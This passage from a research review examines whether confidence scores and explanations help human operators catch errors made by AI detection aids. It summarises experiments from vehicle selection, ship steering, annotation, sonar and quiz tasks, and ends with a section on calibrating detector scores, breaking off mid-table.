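| Confidence label, high transparency | 0.91 | 0.73 | 2.13 | −0.39 | 10.7 s |

High transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity and made correct decisions faster, but it left the correct rejection rate almost unchanged. In a block with 75 correct and 25 wrong recommendations, participants shown high transparency accepted three to five more of the correct ones but caught almost no more of the wrong ones. High transparency also increased their tendency to agree with the recommendations. Showing confidence had no overall effect on any of these measures, or on workload, trust or perceived usability.

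Tatasciore and colleagues found no sign that the two kinds of information worked together. Participants became more sceptical of doubtful advice to about the same degree with either display. The researchers had expected a "somewhat confident" label to prompt participants to examine the aid's calculations, and the transparent display to make the mistake easy to find.

### Why accurate labels caught no more errors

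The participants paid attention to the labels. They caught 74% of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat confident" and 64% of those labelled "highly confident". They also accepted 87% of the correct recommendations when confidence was lower, against 91% when it was higher. The overall result still didn't change, because of the number of errors in each group.

| | Wrong recommendations per block | Share caught | Number caught |
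|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Somewhat confident" | 20 | 74% | 14.8 |
| "Highly confident" | 5 | 64% | 3.2 |
| Both labels together | 25 | 72% | 18.0 |
| No labels | 25 | 72.5% | 18.1 |

Participants caught 18 of the 25 errors whether or not they saw confidence labels. With labels, they caught more of the errors in "somewhat confident" recommendations but fewer of those in "highly confident" ones. The labels changed their response bias (c was −0.23 for "somewhat confident" and −0.53 for "highly confident"), but sensitivity hardly differed (1.87 and 1.80). Participants took longer over "somewhat confident" recommendations and rated them as more work, but were no better at judging whether they were correct.

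A score of 60% can't tell an operator which recommendations to reject. Of 50 recommendations at that level, 30 are right. Someone who accepts them all makes 30 correct decisions, and someone who rejects them all makes 20. Accepting is the better policy, although it catches no errors. In the notation of the checking rule, with score s, false-acceptance loss L and false-rejection loss M, rejecting without a check pays only if

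(1 − s) × L > s × M, which means s < L / (L + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, overriding the AI is the better choice only when its score is below 0.50. In the earlier gun example, where missing a real gun was twice as bad as a false alarm, the limit is about 0.33. The icing aid's low-confidence advice was right 25% of the time, which is below both limits. The 60% label is above both, so participants could benefit from it only by finding out which 20 of the 50 recommendations were wrong.

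Even perfect use of the labels would have helped only a little. An operator who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible should set the response bias to

c = ln[(1 − s) / s] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an operator with a d′ of 2, close to the participants' average. Without labels, the best setting is −0.55, which catches about 17 of the 25 errors and gives 87 correct decisions in 100. With labels, the operator should use −0.20 for "somewhat confident" recommendations and −1.10 for "highly confident" ones. That catches 18 errors and gives 89 correct decisions. The benefit is about one error per hundred missions.

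The experiment was too small to detect a benefit of that size. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in correct rejection rates, calculated from the published standard deviations, extends roughly 6.5 percentage points either way, or about 1.6 errors in 25. Tatasciore and colleagues' result is good evidence against a large benefit in this task, but it doesn't show that the benefit is zero.

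### Eight seconds to act

A second experiment with less time also found no benefit from showing confidence scores. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked 56 students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. An aid recommended a manoeuvre, and participants then had 8 seconds to respond. Half of them saw the aid's confidence, which ranged from 65% to 80%.

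Of the 32 recommendations to turn, eight were wrong. Participants who saw confidence scores followed the wrong recommendations 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those who didn't. This suggests that scores may increase over-reliance, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and eight wrong recommendations per person are too few to be sure. Both groups followed correct recommendations about equally often (76.2% with scores and 74.5% without).

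Recommendations with higher scores were more accurate, but the scores understated the differences in accuracy. The aid was always right at 75–80% confidence and wrong on about four in ten recommendations at 65–69%. A participant who saw 68% on one trial and 76% on another had little reason to treat the two recommendations differently.

Pharmer and colleagues also found that participants followed the aid less on harder problems, averaged across both groups. They may have judged the difficulty partly from the ships' positions, in which case a score based on the same difficulty would have added little. A score is more useful when it reflects a problem operators wouldn't have noticed themselves.

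### Annotators who correct boxes

The clearest recent evidence that a confidence cue can redirect attention comes from image annotation. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to correct the boxes a detector had drawn around objects in driving scenes. Half saw plain boxes, and the other half saw each edge coloured on a scale from blue to red according to the detector's uncertainty about that edge's position.

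A detector can be almost sure that an object is a cyclist and still draw the box in the wrong place. The colours showed doubt about the position of the box and, unlike the usual confidence score, gave no information about whether the object was real. Participants therefore had to decide whether to move an edge, which is easier to judge by eye than whether a few dark pixels are a gun.

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered. A perfect match scores 100%. The detector's own boxes averaged 86.9%. Participants raised this to 88.28% without colours and 88.98% with them. The difference was only 0.70 points, but the improvement over the detector's boxes was about 50% larger with the colours than without.

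People shown the colours were also faster, taking 24.76 seconds per image instead of 26.69, a saving of 7.2%. The evidence for this is weaker than for quality, because the overall saving was statistically significant in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one. On the harder images, the saving was significant in both.

Across the 10,574 individual boxes, people who worked without colours tended to adjust boxes that already fitted well and leave the uncertain ones alone. People who saw colours made fewer changes to the certain boxes and more to the uncertain ones. Both groups rated their mental effort about the same, so the colours seem to have redirected people's effort without making the job feel easier.

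The colours did not significantly improve quality or speed on easy images. They improved quality on images of medium difficulty and saved about 2.8 seconds on the most difficult ones. After Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues adjusted for the initial quality of the detector's boxes, the quality gain was statistically significant on the harder images but no longer across all images. A cue like this is therefore likely to help mainly in crowded or ambiguous scenes.

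Annotators work under much less pressure than operators in an alert room. They can spend 25 seconds on a still image, and nobody is in danger. The experiment shows that people can use a display of uncertainty to find errors, but not that they can do so with a drone approaching.

### When a score can redirect a check

Annotators had about six boxes in each image and could divide their time among them, so time saved on a blue box could go to a red one. In the vehicle task, each mission had its own 25-second limit, so a quick decision on a confident recommendation left no extra time for a doubtful one. Participants weren't short of time anyway, since they typically used about 11 seconds.

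Participants in the vehicle task also seem to have checked most recommendations whether or not they saw a label. During practice missions without the aid, they chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time, compared with 75% for the aid. People who can work out the answer themselves, and have time to do it, don't need a score to know which recommendations to check. Most of their remaining errors happen when their own check fails, and a lower score doesn't correct those.

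A simple model makes the dependence clear. Suppose an operator has time to check only some detections, and the scores lead the operator to move m checks from high-scored detections to low-scored ones. The low-scored detections are wrong at a rate e₁ and the high-scored ones at a rate e₂. If a check reveals an error with probability q, the expected number of extra errors caught is

m × q × (e₁ − e₂)

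With error rates of 40% and 10%, as in the vehicle task, and a q of 0.70, operators catch 0.21 extra errors per moved check, or about one for every five. Even if operators understand the scores perfectly, redirecting checks catches no extra errors when they already check everything (m = 0), when checking reveals nothing (q = 0), or when the scores fail to separate right detections from wrong ones (e₁ = e₂).

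This account fits most of the results. The annotators could redirect their checks, and a misplaced edge is easy to see, while the vehicle participants had few checks to redirect. The pilots benefited for a different reason, because their aid's low-confidence advice was wrong so often that they did better to reject it without checking. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that graded alarms helped in earlier experiments where participants had a second task, and so perhaps less time to verify each alarm. The explanation remains a hypothesis, since the experiments also differed in participants, tasks and displays, and nobody has varied the opportunity to check while holding the rest constant.

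In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues show that people judge a classifier's labels less accurately when the images are unclear. Their 74 participants accepted or corrected the labels a classifier had given to 160 images. Half the labels were wrong, and half the images were cropped and blurred. Participants accepted 7% of the wrong labels on clear images but 31% on unclear ones. They also accepted fewer of the correct labels on unclear images, 60% compared with 87% on clear ones.

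Each participant used one display without confidence information and three that showed it in different ways. The share of labels they accepted stayed between 45% and 47%, and trust didn't change significantly. Trials took 16.4 seconds on average without confidence information and between 17.1 and 19.2 seconds with it. Ingram and colleagues found no sign that the display's effect depended on image clarity. People caught nearly all the errors on clear images, which left little room for improvement, but on unclear images the scores could in principle have made up for missing evidence. Most participants preferred having confidence information, so operators' preferences are a poor guide to whether a score helps them.

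Price's own experiment used a much slower task, choosing a prescription drug plan. There too, people who saw the aid's confidence in any form performed no better than people who didn't. Price distinguishes tasks in which people lack information from tasks in which they lack the mental capacity to use it. More information can help only with the first problem. An overloaded drone operator could have both problems, and a score would then help only if it let the operator ignore something else.

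### Cadets identifying aircraft

Confidence scores can change which detections operators check only if operators respond to the scores, and people differ in how much they do. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

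In this experiment, "confidence" referred to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, and participants saw no score for individual aircraft. They were told either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still in progress. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

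On the easier images, where participants could verify the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in roughly 45% of trials. The cadets therefore over-relied on the AI less than the civilians did without under-relying on it more, which is the pattern a designer would want from training.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference. Their comparison can't establish that, because the cadets took part three years after the civilians and differed from them in other ways. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds against the civilians' 52%, which suggests they were better able to check the advice. But practice accuracy didn't predict who followed wrong recommendations once Kahn and colleagues accounted for group and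 background.

The experiment also can't show that statements about confidence help people catch errors, because Kahn and colleagues varied the accuracy of the advice independently of how well tested the adviser was said to be. It was reasonable to trust the well-tested adviser more, but within the experiment that description gave no information about which recommendations were wrong. The result does suggest that designers shouldn't assume every group of operators will react to the same cue in the same way.

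### Errors with high scores

If operators use scores as intended, they spend less time on detections with high scores and miss more of the errors among them. The ideal operator in the vehicle task, with a d′ of 2, would catch 67% of all errors without labels. With labels, that operator would catch 79% of the "somewhat confident" errors but only 46% of the "highly confident" ones. The operator makes more correct decisions overall by accepting a greater risk of missing errors in the "highly confident" recommendations.

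The real participants made a smaller adjustment in the same direction. Tatasciore and colleagues assigned the labels at random among the wrong recommendations, so the "highly confident" errors weren't systematically harder to spot. The label itself therefore caused the drop from 74% to 64% of errors caught. The transparent display didn't significantly reduce that drop.

The effect can be much larger when operators can't look again. In Spain and Bliss's *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, 41 students saw simulated radar images for one second each. After each image disappeared, an aid reported that a target was present with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence, which matched how often a target was there. The students then decided from memory whether they had seen one.

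| Aid's confidence that a target was present | False reports, clear images | False reports, poor images |
|---|---:|---:|
| No aid | 36% | 57% |
| 25% | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 40% | 58% |
| 75% | 63% | 81% |

The percentages are the share of images without a target in which participants reported one. At 75% confidence, they made far more false reports than with no aid. Three in four of those images contained a target, so leaning towards "target" was sensible on average, but an operator who confirms most of what the aid is confident about will catch few of its confident mistakes. Spain and Bliss also told some participants that the aid was advanced and others that it was obsolete. On poor images, the supposedly advanced aid led to more false reports at 50% confidence, so an aid's reputation can add to the effect of its score.

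Many errors can also have high scores. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 detections scored 0.95 and 100 scored 0.60. If the scores are calibrated, the first group contains 50 errors and the second contains 40. An operator who checks only the second group misses more than half of the errors, although starting with the low scores is still the best use of limited time.

Tatasciore and colleagues warn that relying on confidence is also a problem when the aid has missed relevant information or has no access to it. For example, an aid that detects a stage pistol may have no information that a rehearsal is under way. A high score then discourages operators from using their knowledge of the building when it is most valuable.

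Whether a check is compulsory should depend on the consequences of the decision as well as the score. With the values from the earlier gun example, checking a detection scored 0.95 brings an expected gain of 3.5 units and a loss of 19.5. If accepting a false detection would do ten times as much harm, for example because it triggers an armed response, the gain rises to 35, which is more than the loss. In that case, operators should look at the image before they act on any detection, however high its score.

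## What fuller explanations add and what they cost

A confidence score doesn't show what might be wrong with a detection. A fuller explanation could help by giving the operator something specific to check, but most experiments have found no such benefit. People who see explanations often accept more of the AI's outputs, including wrong ones, and sometimes take longer to decide. The experiments that did find a benefit suggest that an explanation helps when it points to a fact the operator can verify quickly.

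### Heat maps for mine hunters

The test closest to operators' real work comes from mine hunting. Richard and colleagues (2024), in *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, started from navies' reluctance to accept automatic target recognition even when it performs almost as well as an expert. They applied several heat-map methods to neural networks that classify sonar images of the seabed. They then asked operators to classify images with different amounts of help, from none to the network's classification with a heat map.

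The heat maps didn't improve the operators' classifications, and they slowed their responses. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, which appears to describe the same tests, measured false alarms as well as correct classifications. Half the operators thought the heat maps had some use. Their opinion could matter to a navy that wants its crews to accept the software, but it isn't a reason to expect fewer errors.

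One extra second on each of 1,000 objects adds up to about 17 minutes over a survey, which the operator could have spent on the most doubtful objects.

The heat maps may have highlighted what operators were already looking at. A mine on sonar typically appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it, and a trained operator examines both. If the network also relies on the echo and the shadow, its heat map will look much the same for a mine and for a rock of similar shape, so the operator has to read an extra image that provides no new evidence.

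*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that ordinary heat maps did not change how long people took to answer questions about a classifier. People took 70% longer with a richer display, which linked several versions of the image with different patches visible, than with heat maps. With an earlier version of that display, they had taken 140% longer than with no explanation and hadn't performed better, largely because they spent their time matching patches in the display to patches in the image. A redesign with arrows cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy from 66% to 86%.

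Those participants were showing how well they understood the classifier, not catching its errors, so the gain in accuracy may not apply in an alert room. The finding about time probably does apply. An operator comparing a heat map with the original image also has to match one picture to another, and marking the relevant spot on the image itself would save some of that effort.

### Scores and explanations compared directly

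Two experiments from 2020 shaped the debate about whether to show scores or explanations. In the first, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They then received information from an AI and chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

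When the AI's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the score chose the AI's prediction more often than those who didn't. Below that level, there was little difference. The pattern held even for participants who had to hand over the decision to the AI without seeing its prediction.

Final accuracy didn't improve. Participants on their own were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people's own answers were therefore no better than the AI's when its confidence was low, and that people seldom disagreed with it when its confidence was high. Participants predicting income also had little to check, because a closer look at a census record wouldn't show what the person earned.

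In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a chart of coloured bars. Each bar showed how much one fact about the person, such as age or occupation, raised or lowered the prediction. They thought the chart might indirectly reveal low confidence, because no single fact would then stand out. But participants adopted the AI's predictions about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, much like those who saw only the prediction. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the score, the chart and the prediction alone.

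Only nine people saw the chart, and the comparison groups came from the first experiment, so this is weak evidence against factor lists in general. The chart contained much the same information as the score, but a reader had to weigh the bars against each other to find it. A hurried operator is unlikely to do that, which probably explains why the score worked better as a signal of doubt.

Designers are more likely to add an explanation to a confidence score than to replace the score with one. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of adding explanations, with about 100 people for each display. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had help from the AI saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation,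 either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In many earlier experiments the AI had been far more accurate, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the AI could raise their accuracy and look helpful. With accuracy about equal, people could gain most by recognising when the AI was wrong.

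On beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and score reached 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. For the reviews, a researcher picked out convincing phrases by hand, and these helped no more than the AI's own highlights, so poor explanations are unlikely to be the only reason for the lack of improvement.

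Explaining the recommended answer involved a trade-off that the averages hide. It tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Take 50 reviews with 42 correct recommendations and eight wrong ones, and suppose, using invented figures, that an explanation raised accuracy by two percentage points on the correct recommendations and lowered it by ten points on the wrong ones. Overall accuracy would barely change, but people would catch fewer of the AI's errors. Designers should therefore look at the correct rejection rate separately.

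As in the sonar tests, people's opinions were more favourable than their results. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the recommendation and score. Participants also had plenty of time, taking about 17 seconds over each review and a minute over each logic question. An explanation that doesn't help at that pace is even less likely to help someone who has five seconds.

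### Reasons that persuade

Other experiments left out confidence scores and compared predictions with and without an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) tested 300 people on two tasks, predicting a person's income or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. A third had no AI, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a short rule that was sufficient for it.

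Seeing the AI's predictions improved accuracy on the income task, but adding the rule brought no significant gain on either task. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some sense of when the AI was mistaken, but the rule didn't significantly improve that sense. Ten of the 100 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with four of the 100 who also saw rules. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that explanations help people outperform the AI.

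Language models can now explain every output in a fluent paragraph, which is easier to follow than a rule. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict people's incomes and students' exam results and explain each prediction in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each of the 320 participants saw either the predictions alone or predictions with explanations in one of these styles.

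Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four displays, but participants followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction. The most persuasively worded text had less effect, perhaps because people found it overdone. Designers therefore can't prevent over-reliance just by asking for neutral wording.

When Marusich and colleagues analyzed correct and wrong predictions separately, they found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones in some conditions. That would explain why following the AI more didn't make people more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the finding is tentative, but it is consistent with the results for beer reviews and logic questions, where explanations also made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

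In signal detection terms, such explanations make operators more likely to agree with the AI (response bias) without making them better at telling correct detections from false ones (sensitivity). That may be acceptable when the AI is nearly always right and operators reject too many correct detections, but it works against a human check meant to catch errors.

The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, and the reported times understate the delay because timing started only after the last word appeared. The words appeared one at a time, with an average pause of about 0.06 seconds per word, so a 60-word explanation would take nearly 4 seconds to appear. People could read during that time, but an operator with a drone approaching would still have to wait. A fair test should start timing when the alert arrives.

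These results match the wider literature. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that adding explanations based on factors or rules to an AI's prediction often doesn't improve people's decisions.

### Experts who see both

Crowd workers may use explanations differently from professionals, who know what to look for. In the breast ultrasound study by Rezaeian and colleagues, the 28 clinicians trusted the AI's diagnosis less, agreed with it less and took longer when they saw a score below 90% than when they saw no score. Trust and agreement fell only slightly, by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but low scores should make clinicians more cautious in this way.

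High confidence scores were associated with slightly lower diagnostic accuracy, which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to over-reliance. Oddly, they report that a drop of 1.5 percentage points with high scores was statistically significant, while a drop of 8.7 points with low scores was not. Until someone repeats the test, this is weak evidence that high scores cause clinicians to over-rely on the AI.

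Marking the tumour's location raised stress by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale compared with showing the diagnosis alone. Ratings of mental demand didn't differ significantly between displays, so the increase reported for the most detailed one is doubtful. All the clinicians saw the displays in the same order, from simplest to most detailed, so practice or tiredness could have hidden or exaggerated the effects. The experiment is therefore only limited evidence on whether clinicians need the tumour outline as well as the score.

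A quiz tournament gave a more favourable result for explanations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who worked in teams with AI systems. For each question, the team agreed on a first answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, before giving its final answer. First answers were right 42.8% of the time and final answers 81.7%.

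An observer noted what teams relied on when they revised their answers. Teams most often followed agreement between the two AI systems (54.8% of decisions) or their own knowledge (35.0%), and seldom relied on explanations (4.4%) or confidence scores (2.2%). Decisions based on confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time.

The scores were a poor guide because different people had built the AI systems, and a 90% score from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%, so a team that followed the higher score would have lost the point.

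Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, a team's first answer matched that of a system with 95% confidence. A second system disagreed with 80% confidence but based its explanation on the wording of the question. The team preferred the second system's evidence and switched to its answer, which was correct.

Good explanations mattered more than scores in this tournament, but the scores were badly calibrated, so the result doesn't show that explanations would also beat well-calibrated scores. Gor and colleagues didn't assign explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may also have been better at answering the questions. The players could discuss the evidence, which an operator handling alerts alone can't do.

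### Facts an operator can check

Some experiments have found a clear benefit from explanations. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, 30 people diagnosed anomalies with an AI agent, once with explanations and once without. With explanations, they performed better and reported more trust and better awareness of the situation. The type of task may have contributed, since a person diagnosing a fault can often check the suggested cause against other signs.

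Book reviews were also an exception in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. When the AI was wrong, highlighting the evidence for its answer improved accuracy by about 5% compared with showing only the score. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that most people could judge correctly by themselves. The researchers suggest participants saw these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. Readers can also see at once when a highlighted sentence doesn't support the AI's answer, which may have helped.

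The checking rule introduced earlier can express this condition more exactly. Suppose an explanation names a fact, such as a visible trigger guard, and the operator rejects the detection if the fact turns out to be false. Then q is the chance that the fact is false when the detection is wrong, and r is the chance that it is false when the detection is right. If the detection has a calibrated score s and the fact turns out to be false, the odds that the detection is wrong become

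(1 − s) / s × q / r

With the values from the earlier gun example, q is 0.70 and r is 0.05, so a failed check multiplies the odds that the detection is wrong by 14. A detection scored 0.60 has a 40% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 90% if the operator finds no trigger guard and falls to about 17% if the trigger guard is there. The operator therefore has a good reason to treat two detections with the same score differently.

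An explanation doesn't help operators catch errors if q and r are equal. If a heat map highlights the object in the box whether the detection is right or wrong, the chance of an error stays at 40%. The same is true of a written reason such as "dark object in the right hand", which fits a phone as well as a gun. Both can accurately describe what the detector responded to, but they may also make the detection look better supported than it is.

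The operator must also be able to check the fact in the time available. A trigger guard is visible in a sharp close-up but not in a distant figure a few pixels wide. For a distant drone, a reason based on its flight path may be easier to check than one based on its shape. Designers can shorten the check by marking the exact spot on the image.

Sometimes the most useful fact is one the AI didn't take into account. A guard who knows that the drama club is rehearsing can quickly see that a gun detector didn't factor that in. But people easily overlook omissions, which may be why the missing symbols in the vehicle-selection experiment didn't help them reject wrong advice. A short line such as "school events not considered" would probably be easier to notice than a missing symbol.

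A reason that sounds specific can also be false. Gor and colleagues found that quiz players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or closely resembled the question's wording, but a proper understanding of the question in the explanation was a better sign that the answer was right. A written reason could mislead an operator in the same way by mentioning a trigger guard that the image doesn't show, so written reasons help only operators who check them against the image.

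These conditions favour short explanations. Operators may catch more errors with one fact they can confirm in two seconds than with a paragraph listing six, because operators who have to read all six will often stop checking them. None of these experiments compared short, checkable reasons with scores in a timed detection task, so a designer who wants to use such reasons should test them against a score-only display.

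### Explaining only the doubtful detections

A common compromise is to show a score on every detection and an explanation only when the score is low. Bansal and colleagues tested a related design, in which the display always explained the AI's recommended answer and also explained the next most likely answer when the AI was less confident. For example, when the AI wrongly judged a book review to be positive with 62.7% confidence, the display highlighted the most negative sentence as well as the most positive one.

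They set the threshold so that half of the 50 reviews fell below it. That half contained seven of the AI's eight errors, so in principle the design could direct people's attention to those seven while keeping the display simple for the other 25 reviews. The threshold was about 89%, which few operators would consider low confidence. A designer who showed explanations only for scores below 70%, say, might have covered far fewer errors.

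Seeing both sides made people agree with the AI less often on the doubtful reviews, as intended, but their final accuracy wasn't significantly higher than with the score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because people who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves, and because people had to spot errors in confident recommendations without seeing any counter-argument. The AI made one confident error, and the explanation gave evidence only for the wrong answer.

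By contrast, the earlier example of 1,000 detections scored 0.95 and 100 scored 0.60 has 50 errors among the high-scored detections and 40 among the low-scored ones. Suppose each explanation takes 1.5 seconds to read, and that operators who choose which explanations to open do so for 80% of the low-scored detections and 5% of the high-scored ones. The table compares four ways of deciding which detections get an explanation.

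| Explanation shown for | Explanations read | Wrong detections explained | Reading time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every detection | 1,100 | 90 | 27.5 min |
| Low scores only | 100 | 40 | 2.5 min |
| Detections the operator chooses | 130 | about 35 | 3.3 min |
| Low scores and a random tenth of high scores | 200 | 45 | 5 min |

Explaining only the low-scoring detections saves 25 minutes of reading but leaves 50 of the 90 errors without an explanation. An operator reads an average of 2.5 explanations per error among the low scores, compared with 20 among the high scores. Whether the extra 25 minutes are worthwhile depends on how much harm a high-scoring error would do and whether the explanation would reveal it.

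Letting operators choose which explanations to open is slightly worse in this example, because they open some for high-scored detections, which are mostly right, and skip some for low-scored ones. The larger problem is that operators have no reason to open an explanation when an error looks convincing, which may partly explain why Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found no gain from adaptable displays.

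Explanations on request keep the main view clear and let an operator who notices something odd look further, without making every other operator read the same details. They also suit work that can wait, such as checking stored sonar images or reviewing detections after a shift. But designers shouldn't count on them to help operators find errors that nobody suspects.

Catching confident errors requires a trigger for explanations other than a low score, such as the harm a wrong decision would do or disagreement with a second detector. If a second detector disagreed with 60% of the confident errors and 5% of the confident correct detections, it would trigger about 78 more explanations, covering 30 of the 50 confident errors. The same number of explanations chosen at random would cover about four.

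The quiz tournament somewhat supports using disagreement as a warning. Teams switched to the AI systems' answer 82% of the time when both systems gave the same correct answer, but switched only 45% of the time when the systems disagreed, even if one of them was right. Agreement also misled teams, who gave up correct first answers more than 10% of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer. Two detectors trained on similar images are likely to share some mistakes, such as taking the same stage pistol for a real gun, and their agreement would make those mistakes harder to catch.

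## Producing a score that tracks real errors

Checking low-scored detections first catches more errors only if the detector gives lower scores when it is wrong, which developers can't assume. A detector's raw score rarely equals the true chance that a detection is right, so developers have to compare scores with known answers and then correct them.

### Why a raw score isn't a probability

For each possible class, a neural network computes a number of any size, called a logit, which a formula then converts to a value between 0 and 1. For a single class, the formula is usually the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns a logit of 0 into 0.50 and a logit of 2.75 into 0.94. The result looks like a probability, but the conversion doesn't account for how often detections with that value are correct.

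Training tends to make confidence scores too high. A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that a large network eventually classifies almost every training example correctly, and can then reduce the loss further by becoming more confident. They compared an older five-layer network with a 110-layer one. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy. A more accurate detector can therefore have less trustworthy scores than the one it replaces.

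Filtering a detector's boxes adds another source of error to its scores. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that one common detector was overconfident about objects only when its boxes were filtered. One likely reason is that non-maximum suppression keeps only the highest of several uncertain scores, which is often too high.

### Measuring the gap

The standard measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts predictions into bins by score, finds the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

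Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, adapted this measure for detectors as the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). They replaced accuracy with precision, the share of detections that match a real object. In its simplest form,

D-ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |precision_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of detections in bin m and N is the total. A detection matches if it has the right class and its box overlaps a hand-drawn one closely enough (shared area divided by total area, as in the annotation experiment).

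Suppose one bin holds 200 detections with an average score of 0.90, and 150 of them are real. Precision is 150 / 200 = 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. If the test set has 1,000 detections, this bin adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the D-ECE. With 200 detections, the 95% margin of error on the precision is about 6 percentage points, so the gap is probably not due to chance. With only 20 detections, the margin would be about 19 points.

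The result depends on how much overlap the tester requires. Küppers and colleagues measured the Faster R-CNN detector on photographs of everyday objects. With the same scores, its error was 19.2% when a match required an overlap of 0.6 and 32.5% when it required 0.75. A tester should therefore choose an overlap that suits the job, since even a loose box around a gun, for example, is a useful alert.

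A single average can also hide where the scores are wrong. Küppers and colleagues found larger errors near the edges of the image, where a pedestrian about to cross a road might first appear. Their measure can group detections by the position or size of the box as well as by score. One detector had an error of 11.4% when detections were grouped by score and size. A correction based on the score alone reduced this only to 10.7%, while one that also used box size reduced it to 4.7%. Box size matters when drones search for missing people, because a distant person covers only a few pixels.

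The average calibration error can be low even if the highest scores are badly wrong, since those may be a small share of all detections. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the error in the worst bin. An operator who leaves every detection above 0.90 unchecked depends mainly on the top bin, so a developer should report each bin's error as well as the average. The bins should contain detections, not whole images, since one image can have hundreds of detections, as *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) points out.

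The confidence threshold affects the comparison too. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that the detector with the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30 had the best at 0.70. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) warns against choosing the threshold with the lowest calibration error. A very high threshold might leave only a few accurately scored detections and miss most objects. It is safer to set the threshold by weighing missed objects against false detections, and then measure calibration on the remaining detections.

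### Correcting the score on held-out data

A developer can correct the scores without retraining the detector. This requires images that the detector didn't see in training and in which people have marked the real objects. One method, isotonic regression, assumes only that a higher raw score never means the detection is less likely to be right.

The developer runs the detector on the held-out images, marks each detection as correct or wrong, and sorts the detections by score. The method then calculates the share of correct detections at each score level. If a level has a lower share than the level below it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined share. It repeats this until the share never falls as the score rises. A new detection's corrected score is the share for its level. In this invented example, the share falls only between 0.65 and 0.75.

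| Raw score | Held-out detections | Correct | Share correct | Corrected score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.55 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
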